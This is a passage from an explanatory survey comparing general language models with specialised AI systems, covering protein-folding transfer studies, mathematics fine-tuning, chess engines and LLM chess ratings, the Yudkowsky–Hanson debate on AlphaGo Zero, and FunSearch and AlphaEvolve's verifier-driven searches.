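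The two systems also differ in their training, so routing through Qwen may not explain the whole gap. The baseline updated all of SimpleFold's weights for 10,000 steps on stretches of up to 256 residues. Calpha's connector trained for 30,000 steps, the last 10,000 on stretches of up to 512. Longer stretches should have helped Calpha on long chains, and in a separate experiment they improved its score on those chains by 0.015. Training SimpleFold's weights along with the connector made Calpha's scores slightly worse. Qwen's states may lose information about how distant parts of a chain relate to each other, but this is conjecture.

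### Where Calpha's folding ability comes from

Calpha shows that a language model can be part of an accurate folding system. The claim that Qwen itself has learned to fold is much weaker, because SimpleFold and ESM2 contribute so much. When the small folding network started from random weights, its TM-score was only 0.270 by the time the pretrained version had reached 0.672. The team also tried a run without ESM2's features and stopped it early, but its scores up to then were well below those of the main run.

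Qwen's protein training probably helped too. With ESM2's features but no protein training, Qwen's states gave a score of 0.476, compared with 0.712 for an early protein-trained version. The comparison is loose because the experiments used folding networks of different sizes. In the team's comparisons, passing the features through Qwen never made folding more accurate than giving them to SimpleFold directly. Calpha is best described as a hybrid, in which a general model carries information between two specialised systems and controls when the second is used.

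It makes that decision reliably. It produced the marker every time for four of five kinds of folding request, and at least 95% of the time for the fifth. It almost never did so for questions that called for a text answer.

After protein training, the model did worse on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The team tested it on 350 of these questions before and after the training, giving it five worked examples and letting it reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, a loss of about 25 correct answers. With so few questions and one training run, the size of the drop is uncertain. When the team cut the share of general data in training from 25% to 15%, accuracy fell by another five points and the model's protein folding did not improve. This suggests the model was losing general abilities that its training no longer exercised.

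### Twelve questions about each protein

Fold2Reason uses far less training. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 proteins of 29 to 199 residues and wrote a program that generates 12 questions about each. Four ask whether two residues are in contact. Others ask which of two pairs is closer together, which of two residues is nearer the centre, or whether two segments point the same way. The hardest asks the model to pick the right summary of the structure from 32 candidates. The program computes every answer from the coordinates, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

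A folding program probably predicted the structures of Fold2Reason's training proteins, because the proteins carry pLDDT scores, although the paper presents the structures as solved. If they were predicted, Fold2Reason used the output of a specialised system to train a general one.

Qwen's original weights stay frozen. Training changes only small adapters, using a method called LoRA. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

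W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B and A are thin matrices with a shared inner dimension r of 16, and α, which sets the strength of the change, is 32. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 17 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000. All the adapters combined have 43 million weights, about half a percent of the model's total.

During training, the full version also has two protein modules. One, which the paper calls a workspace, passes information between residues and condenses the result into 16 vectors that Qwen receives before the questions. The other is a frozen decoder that turns the workspace's output into coordinates. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

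L = L_qa + L_geo

L_qa is the average of −log p over the 12 correct answers and an end marker, where p is the probability the model gives to each. L_geo measures errors in the decoded structure. Because the decoder is frozen, training can reduce L_geo only by changing the workspace or the adapters.

The team removed both modules before testing and kept only the adapted Qwen. The ten benchmarks contain 76,725 questions and cover spatial puzzles, questions about video, graphs, chemistry, laboratory work, college science and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. None involves folding a protein. The average of the ten scores rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Training with three random seeds gave gains of 3.19, 3.12 and 3.40 points, so the result does not depend on a lucky run. Each run took about half an hour on four GPUs.

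### What the controls rule out

Almost any brief training might improve a model's scores, for example by teaching it to answer in the expected form. The team therefore trained three control models on sets of the same size with the same number of answers:

- The hidden-shape control used real proteins and questions but took the 12 answers from a random shape that the model never received. The answers were consistent with each other but had nothing to do with the protein's real shape.
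- The copying control added an answer code to each question and trained the model to repeat it.
- The shuffled control took the answers from the same questions about another protein. About 43% of these were still correct by coincidence.

| What the model trained on | Change in ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Real answers, with both protein modules | +3.23 points |
| Real answers, adapters only | +3.22 |
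| Geometry loss, without the answer loss | +0.68 |
| Hidden-shape control | +0.92 |
| Copying control | −0.09 |
| Shuffled control | −0.27 |

The controls had no protein modules, so the fair comparison is with the adapters-only version, which gained as much as the full one. The controls rule out the simplest explanations for that gain. Neither practice at producing short, valid answers nor practice with the right mix of answers paired with the wrong proteins raised the average, so it made a difference that the answers were correct.

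Fold2Reason's advantage over the three controls is clear only in its average gain across benchmarks. On the laboratory and college science benchmarks, two of the controls gained more.

All three controls also trained the model on answers that it could either simply copy or could not work out from the protein. None used solvable questions in the same format about another subject, such as distances between towns. Without such a control, it is impossible to tell whether the effect depends on protein structure or whether any moderately difficult questions with correct answers would produce it.

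The effect also depends on the model. With adapters alone, the gains were 5.41 points for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.84 for a 4-billion-parameter one and 1.53 for InternVL3.5-8B. Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT showed no measurable effect: its average gain over three seeds was 0.07 points, with a loss on one seed and gains on the other two. Liu and colleagues do not know why Gemma differs.

### What Fold2Reason may have learned

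Fold2Reason probably did not learn to reason about space by learning to fold, because it learned very little about folding. A decoder trained on the states of the original Qwen achieved a mean TM-score of 0.174 on FoldBench-334, while Fold2Reason scored 0.169, only a little above a random walk. The abstract reports folding scores around three times those of Qwen, but Qwen's scores there are for coordinates it wrote as text.

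The model hardly learned to answer the protein questions either. In a separate series of runs, the version trained on 1,000 proteins answered 50% of questions about new proteins correctly. Random guessing would score about 43%, and always giving each question's most common answer would score about 46%. In one run with 4,000 proteins, accuracy on new protein questions fell to 13%, but the model still gained 3.1 points on the general benchmarks. Using 3 questions per protein worked as well as using 12.

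The team's analysis of individual tasks suggests that some of the gains may also have come from reducing the original model's bias toward certain answer letters. On 80 questions about assembling cubes in one spatial benchmark, the original Qwen answered D 79 times, although D was never correct, and scored 1.25%. Fold2Reason scored 50%, and this task supplied more than half of the benchmark's gain. On another task, which supplied three quarters of the gain on the team's own spatial benchmark, the original model chose A or B for 946 of 1,000 questions, although the correct answers were spread about evenly among four options.

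Fixing such habits is useful, but it is not the same as reasoning better, and it cannot account for all of the gains. When the team left out both spatial benchmarks, the average over the other eight still rose by 2.77 points, although nobody has checked those eight for similar habits. The shuffled control had the same balanced mix of answers, but its score on the cube benchmark fell slightly.

The test conditions may matter more. The researchers turned off Qwen's step-by-step thinking and asked for only the final answer. Fold2Reason had been trained to answer immediately, so it may have become better at using a question's content when it has to answer at once. This is conjecture, but repeating the test with thinking turned on could check it. If the gain disappeared, the training would have improved quick answers rather than the model's best reasoning. Liu and colleagues leave open whether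 the model gained reusable reasoning, used what it already knew more reliably, or adapted to the answer format.

### Why general ability rose in one project and fell in the other

| | Fold2Reason | Calpha |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed in Qwen | 43 million, in adapters | About 9 billion, all of them |
| Amount of training | 1,000 proteins, three passes | 2 billion tokens, plus 84,658 protein chains |
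| Kind of language training | Immediate one-token answers | Protein tasks (75%) and general text (25%) |
| General test | Ten benchmarks, immediate answers | 350 MMLU-Pro questions, step-by-step reasoning |
| Result | +3.23 points | −7.1 points |

The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Fold2Reason's answer loss covered about 39,000 tokens across all three passes. Small adapters and a short run leave little room to overwrite what the model knew, whereas Calpha's training could change the whole model. The further loss when Calpha's team reduced the general data fits this explanation. So does Fold2Reason's scaling study, where the average gain peaked at 3.70 points with 2,000 proteins and fell to 3.02 with 4,000. At 4,000, scores on one chemistry benchmark and the laboratory benchmark were slightly below those of the original model. However, the 4,000-protein set also included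 less reliable structures.

The difference in results could also come from the tests. Neither project ran the other's test, so Fold2Reason might also lose accuracy on MMLU-Pro with step-by-step reasoning, and Calpha might gain on quick spatial questions. Running both tests on both models would take little compute. Until someone does, it remains a plausible conjecture that light protein training helps general ability and heavy training harms it.

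### How far training on mathematics carries

Researchers have studied skill transfer from narrow training more thoroughly in mathematics, where programs can also check answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They measured transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

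A positive value means performance on other tasks improved along with mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, consistently scored higher than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. The supervised models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation.

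These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another was trained with reinforcement learning using only the final answers. The table shows the mean of four tests in each group.

| Mean score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
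|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, but imitation cut the non-reasoning score by more than half. Almost all of the imitating version's apparent gain in other reasoning came from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. Without that test, its average rises by only about one point, while the reinforcement version's rises by nearly ten. The original model scored so low on planning that it may often have failed to answer in the required form.

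The same test distorts the index, so the separate scores are a better guide. A third version, which imitated solutions written without extended thinking, had an index of +741 for other reasoning even though its coding and medical scores fell. The index was that high because the version's planning score had risen more than sixfold while its gain in mathematics was small.

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does harm by pushing the model further from its original state. The models' next-token probabilities support this, because they shifted much more after imitation than after reinforcement. The measurements of internal states support it less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the version that imitated long solutions and the reinforcement version shifted by similar amounts on average (38.2 and 36.9), but scored 21.1 and 53.2 respectively. The version that imitated short solutions shifted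 by 113.7, yet scored 29.0, higher than the version that imitated long ones.

Calpha's fall resembles the losses after imitation training. But the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning cannot explain why Fold2Reason improved, because Fold2Reason also used supervised training. It was trained on single answers that a program had computed, whereas the mathematics models imitated whole solutions written by another model. This difference and the size of the adapters may both matter, but no experiment has separated their effects.

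### A larger model and the same biology data

*Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes a different claim about specialised training, that a large enough general model can learn more from specialised data than a specialised model does. The main evidence is a comparison on 21 tasks about DNA, RNA and proteins between a specialised model and Intern-S1-Pro, a general model with a trillion parameters trained on both scientific and general data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the specialised model 39.24, although both had trained on the same biological information.

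The specialised model, ChatMultiOmics, was itself a language model. He, Ren and colleagues built it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biological sequences and then on questions about them (*Biology-Instructions*, 2024). A very large language model therefore beat a small one. He and colleagues also describe separate specialised networks that each predict one biological property, often with high accuracy, but the Intern-S1-Pro comparison includes none of them. This makes the comparison weak evidence about how general models compare with systems like AlphaFold.

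The models differed in more than size. The Intern-S1-Pro Team also rewrote the biology data in more fluent language and trained the model further on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Any of these differences could have contributed to the higher score. A better test of whether general training helps would keep the model's size and the biology data fixed and vary only the general data.

The average also combines very different results. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 to ChatMultiOmics's 2.57 on predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, and 72.70 to 19.79 on classifying enzymes. These two tasks account for almost half of its total advantage. It did worse on four tasks, including assigning RNA to families, where it scored 34.50 to ChatMultiOmics's 63.09.

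Unlike Calpha, Intern-S1-Pro did not score lower on MMLU-Pro after its scientific training. It scored 86.6%, compared with 83.5% for its predecessor, Intern-S1. The team had expected negative transfer from mixing scientific and general data. To limit it, they turned database entries into ordinary prose, varied the instructions, and put different system prompts before scientific and general examples so that the model could tell them apart. It is unclear how much these measures helped, because the team does not report results without them and Intern-S1-Pro is four times the size of Intern-S1.

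The same benchmark gives stronger evidence for specialised training than for size. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0, far below the 39.24 scored by ChatMultiOmics, which has 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues also found that when they used lightweight adapters to train the model on the questions and answers, it performed close to chance unless they had first trained it on raw DNA, RNA and protein sequences.

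## Chess and Go engines compared with language models

People have drawn opposing conclusions about general AI from board games. In 2017, people cited a Go program as evidence in a dispute about how suddenly general AI might arrive. More recently, critics have cited language models' weak chess play as a sign that the models cannot reason.

### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human Go games. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied much the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

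*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, its prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches.
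2. Moves that lead to good positions receive more of the search. The share each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p, and AlphaZero chooses its move from π.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, which makes the next search better.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the quantity that training minimises is

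L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum is over the possible moves a.

The network evaluates positions well enough to make up for a much smaller search. In chess, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, evaluated about 70 million.

A short program can list the legal moves in chess and recognise checkmate, so it can provide unlimited exact feedback. Every game AlphaZero plays against itself therefore ends with a correct label that takes only computing time to produce. AlphaFold, by contrast, relied on slow laboratory measurements. Sereda notes in *LLMs and path autonomy* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training, although it used thousands of chips. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, matched AlphaZero without being given the rules, but it still needed a program to run the games and report the results.

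The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. The method was general because it needed no game-specific strategy, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky considered this plausible, and in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view.

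Yudkowsky argued mainly from AlphaGo Zero's simplicity. It had one network where AlphaGo had two, and no handcrafted features, yet it was the strongest version so far. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and special-purpose components from many companies to matter more than architecture. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go expertise and reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself.

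Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he argued that if AI progress had to be slow, specific to each domain and dependent on a large market of suppliers, progress in Go should not have looked as it did.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so the best evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be would come from broadly capable systems. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but held that most value comes from many small ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists innovations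 that greatly improve a system's performance among the evidence that could change his view. AlphaGo Zero was arguably an example, although only in one narrow field.

General models now provide the kind of evidence Hanson wanted, and on architecture it favours Yudkowsky. These models consist largely of one type of layer repeated many times, and the same network can write code, solve mathematical problems and annotate proteins. Yudkowsky has since said that even he was surprised by how little architectural complexity they need. Hanson could still point to the complexity around the network, including several stages of training, carefully selected data and harnesses that can greatly change a model's score.

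The evidence favours Hanson on human knowledge. General models became broadly capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without material of that sort. Developers now also train general models on problems whose answers a program can check, including mathematical proofs, but they start with a model that has already learned from people.

The evidence on the speed of AI progress is mixed. General models took years to reach the level of a strong club player at chess, a game AlphaZero mastered in hours. Several companies also make general models of similar strength, so no single laboratory has left the others far behind. But Hanson estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, and that now looks hard to defend.

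Yudkowsky's conclusion about architecture has held up better than his argument for it. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity depended on Go having exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, so nobody could tell from it whether a simple design would also handle messier tasks. Hanson was right about this limit, but he gave the result too little weight. The program got stronger after its designers removed parts of it, and the same method then worked in two other games, which made it somewhat more likely that simple methods would work elsewhere.

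### Grandmaster chess from a transformer

Chess players usually compare strength by Elo rating. If two players have ratings R and R′, the expected score of the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%. The formula works only within one pool of players, so ratings from different websites or tests are not directly comparable.

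In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer, the type of network behind general-purpose language models, could play chess without searching ahead. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. During a game, it scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

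The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was 2299, which shows how much a rating can depend on the opponents.

The transformer does not search, but it was trained on labels that Stockfish produced by searching. In effect, the network learned to approximate the results of that search in a single step. A program also gave it the legal moves, so it could not play an illegal one.

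Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, gives similar evidence from self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its networks, which has 15 transformer layers and one input for each of the board's 64 squares. Without search, the network plays at grandmaster level and won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

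These results rule out the explanation that general models play poorly because transformers cannot judge chess positions, but they don't show how much chess a transformer can learn from ordinary text, which contains many game records but no engine score for every possible move. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) comes closer to answering that. It studied a language model trained on written records of games and found that the model's internal states encoded where the pieces were. A network can therefore learn to track a board from text, although this one was trained only on chess.

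A hybrid system can have a high rating even when its language model plays poorly on its own. Queen, a small language model from Princeton, contains one of Leela's networks, much as Calpha uses protein networks. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the Leela network alone. When the Princeton team removed that network, the remaining language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This result indicates that most of Queen's strength comes from the chess network, although a language model trained from the start to play alone might do better than 514.

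### General models from 2023 to 2025

Most early general-purpose models played chess badly. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 19.5% of 1,000 puzzles and gave an illegal move in 18.3%. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave an illegal move in 46.4%, while GPT-4o solved 50.1% and gave an illegal move in 12.7%.

The developer Maxim Saplin gave language models an easier test by having them play chess against a program that chose legal moves at random. None won a game, even though they could ask for the board and a list of legal moves.

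The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1700 Elo for it. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes a theory by the blogger Dynomight that a continuation model produces a good next move when given a game record, but that putting the same request into a chat format makes the answers much worse. Dynomight found that careful prompting improved GPT-4o's play.

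*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) expanded the random-opponent test to more than 50 models. Each model played Black in 30 games, received no record of earlier moves and lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid action. Models trained to reason at length won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the other models, which lost 71.9% of their games because they failed to follow the procedure. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, it reached an estimated rating of 758 in games against a chess engine with adjustable levels.

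The form of the test had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random player, counting a draw as half a win. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves in the prompt, so the model only had to choose a move, its score rose to 96.7%. *ChessArena* (2025) shows a similar problem. When o3 played without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of its answers were in the wrong format but only 1.6% were illegal moves, so counting its invalid answers would greatly understate its knowledge of the rules.

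In August 2025, o3 won a knockout chess tournament for eight general models, held by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform. Chessdom reports that the models received only text, had no tools and got no help checking their moves. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had at most four games. Four games are too few to rank the models reliably, so the organisers also ran more than 40 games between each pair for a separate leaderboard.

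Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top places on that leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, but an independent site, ChessBenchLLM, also shows a large gain. It rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 345 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 with high reasoning effort, though only 623 with medium effort.

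### Ratings in November 2026

ChessBenchLLM gives a model the moves so far, its own earlier reasoning and the current board in two notations. A model that plays an illegal move gets one more attempt, and a second illegal move loses the game. The site estimates ratings on the scale of Lichess's slower games by having the models play one another and several programs with fixed ratings. The table shows a selection from mid-November 2026.

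| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
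| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Random player | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The best general models now play like strong club players. ChessBenchLLM estimates that Astra would have a rating of 1763 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and Carbon 2132. Both estimates are rough, and Carbon's is based on 13 games. The site's developer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a repeated weakness. Specialised engines are still far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, which uses a different scale, rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444.

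Illegal moves are now rare but still occur. If a model's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games. At GPT-5.5's rate, the figure is about 73%. Most of these errors do not lose the game, because the model can try again.

Other tests produce quite different ratings. In July 2026, ChessBench, a benchmark unrelated to ChessBenchLLM, rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and GPT-5.5 at 1119. That is a gap of 30 points, compared with about 1,500 on ChessBenchLLM. Different rating scales could shift both models' ratings, but they can't easily explain why the gap is so much smaller. The prompts, the rules on illegal moves or the choice of opponents probably matter too.

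Puzzles avoid some of these problems because each answer is a single move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that a program generated for the test, each with one best move according to Stockfish. When Epoch published it in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two best of five human players scored 75%, on samples of 20 puzzles that were somewhat harder for AI models than the full set. One of these players had an official US rating of 2400.

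### Arguing from weak chess to weak reasoning

Saplin suspected that his random-player test might be as hard for language models as ARC, Chollet's benchmark for measuring learning. By the end of 2025, o3 had won every game of the expanded version of Saplin's test. A chess column in The Spectator called the models' play "woeful" and their "mental model" of the world deficient.

*ChessBench* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the benchmark of the same name, takes the inference furthest. It argues that illegal moves show that a model has lost track of the board, and that this is nearly direct evidence of pattern-matching "without a world model". Its main evidence is that Claude Opus's rate of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when the model was given a list of them. It concludes that the architecture is at fault, because the models have already had far more chess data than any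 person could study.

The architectural conclusion does not follow, because Leela's transformer plays at grandmaster level and the language model trained on game records tracked the board internally. The 8% figure seems to depend heavily on the test, since every version of Claude Opus on ChessBenchLLM makes a legal move on the first attempt at least 85% of the time. A list of legal moves does not always help either. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to request one, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%.

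Chess skill was a poor guide to these models' mathematical ability in particular. The same issue of The Aggregate Digest reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its chess rating was slightly below that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that was far weaker at mathematics. OpenAI reports 98% on the same tier for GPT-6 Astra, which still plays chess at club level.

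Chollet's point about skill at one task also applies to a lack of skill, because developers can build a capable general model without training it much on chess. Similarly, people don't doubt a mathematician's ability if she plays chess badly because she has never studied it. Kolasani and colleagues did find a moderate positive correlation between models' chess results and their competitive programming scores, so weak chess play was some evidence of weaker reasoning, but it could not show whether a model reasons at all.

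## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models paired with a scoring program

For some problems in mathematics, as in chess, a short program can score an answer exactly even when nobody knows how to find a good one. Google DeepMind built two systems that pair a language model with such a program, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both have improved on the best results mathematicians had published, but it is harder to say how much the language model contributed.

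### FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Lines that wrap around the edges of the grid also count. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and mathematicians do not know how large a cap set can be.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gave FunSearch a skeleton program that builds a cap set one point at a time. At each step, the skeleton adds the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The language model only has to write the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

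1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and counts the points in the cap set it produces.
4. FunSearch discards versions that crash, run too long or break the rules, and stores the others with their scores.

FunSearch evolves several separate populations of programs at the same time. Every four hours, it deletes the worse half and restarts each deleted population from a good program in one of the remaining ones, so the search does not get stuck on one idea.

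FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples from Codey, a Google language model for code, which had no special training on these problems.

People also contributed during the search. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program it had written, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

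### AlphaEvolve and its open problems

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a larger version of the same loop. The language model can edit whole files of code, and the prompt can include instructions, research papers and earlier test results. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

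For most mathematical problems, the program that AlphaEvolve improves is itself a search program. It starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. A single response from the language model can therefore start a conventional search through millions of candidates.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

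In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that such results mattered much to mathematics. He found the work behind the earlier record of 592 more interesting because its methods seemed likely to lead further. He also complained that the team had described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and had not reported how much human time or computing the results took.

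Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) later provided much of what he asked for. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports on 67 problems, including some where AlphaEvolve fell short of the known result. They found that it does best at constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

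### The 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4 by 4 matrix is also a 2 by 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

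Novikov and colleagues started with a standard optimisation program, which AlphaEvolve improved through 15 successive changes. The scoring program ran each version from several random starting points. It also rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the resulting method was exact rather than approximate.

Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, but critics replied that better methods already existed. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a user forum for the mathematics software Maple, points out that Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman's method required dividing by 2, and *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed that requirement.

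Those methods, however, assume that a × b equals b × a. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the methods fail when the entries are blocks. A method that works on blocks can be applied repeatedly to multiply much larger matrices. If it needs R multiplications for a 4 by 4 matrix, then for an n by n matrix it needs about

n^(log₄ R)

The exponent is 2.807 for R = 49 and 2.792 for R = 48, which saves about 10% of the multiplications for matrices with 1,024 rows. The claim of a first improvement is correct for methods that work on blocks, a restriction that Novikov and colleagues state in a footnote. For a single pair of 4 by 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, Waksman's method already used fewer multiplications.

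Davis raised a different objection. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. The method would then need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. In the same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) resolved this objection by presenting a variant that avoids complex numbers.

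DeepMind had previously built a specialised system for this task, AlphaTensor. For 4 by 4 matrices, it had beaten 49 multiplications only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve, which used general language models, improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. This partly supports Nielsen's expectation that general models will catch up with specialised systems at their own tasks. But AlphaEvolve is a hybrid, and nobody showed that Gemini could have found the method in a conversation.

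### Why a verifier makes rare successes useful

A simple calculation shows how a model that almost always fails can still be part of a successful system. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

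Researchers use the same name, pass@k, for the share of a set of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Attempts, with p = 0.0001 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A single answer from this model is almost certainly wrong. With 10,000 attempts and a perfect verifier, the model solves the problem 63% of the time. The extra attempts help little without a verifier, because an answer picked at random from the 10,000 is still right only 0.01% of the time.

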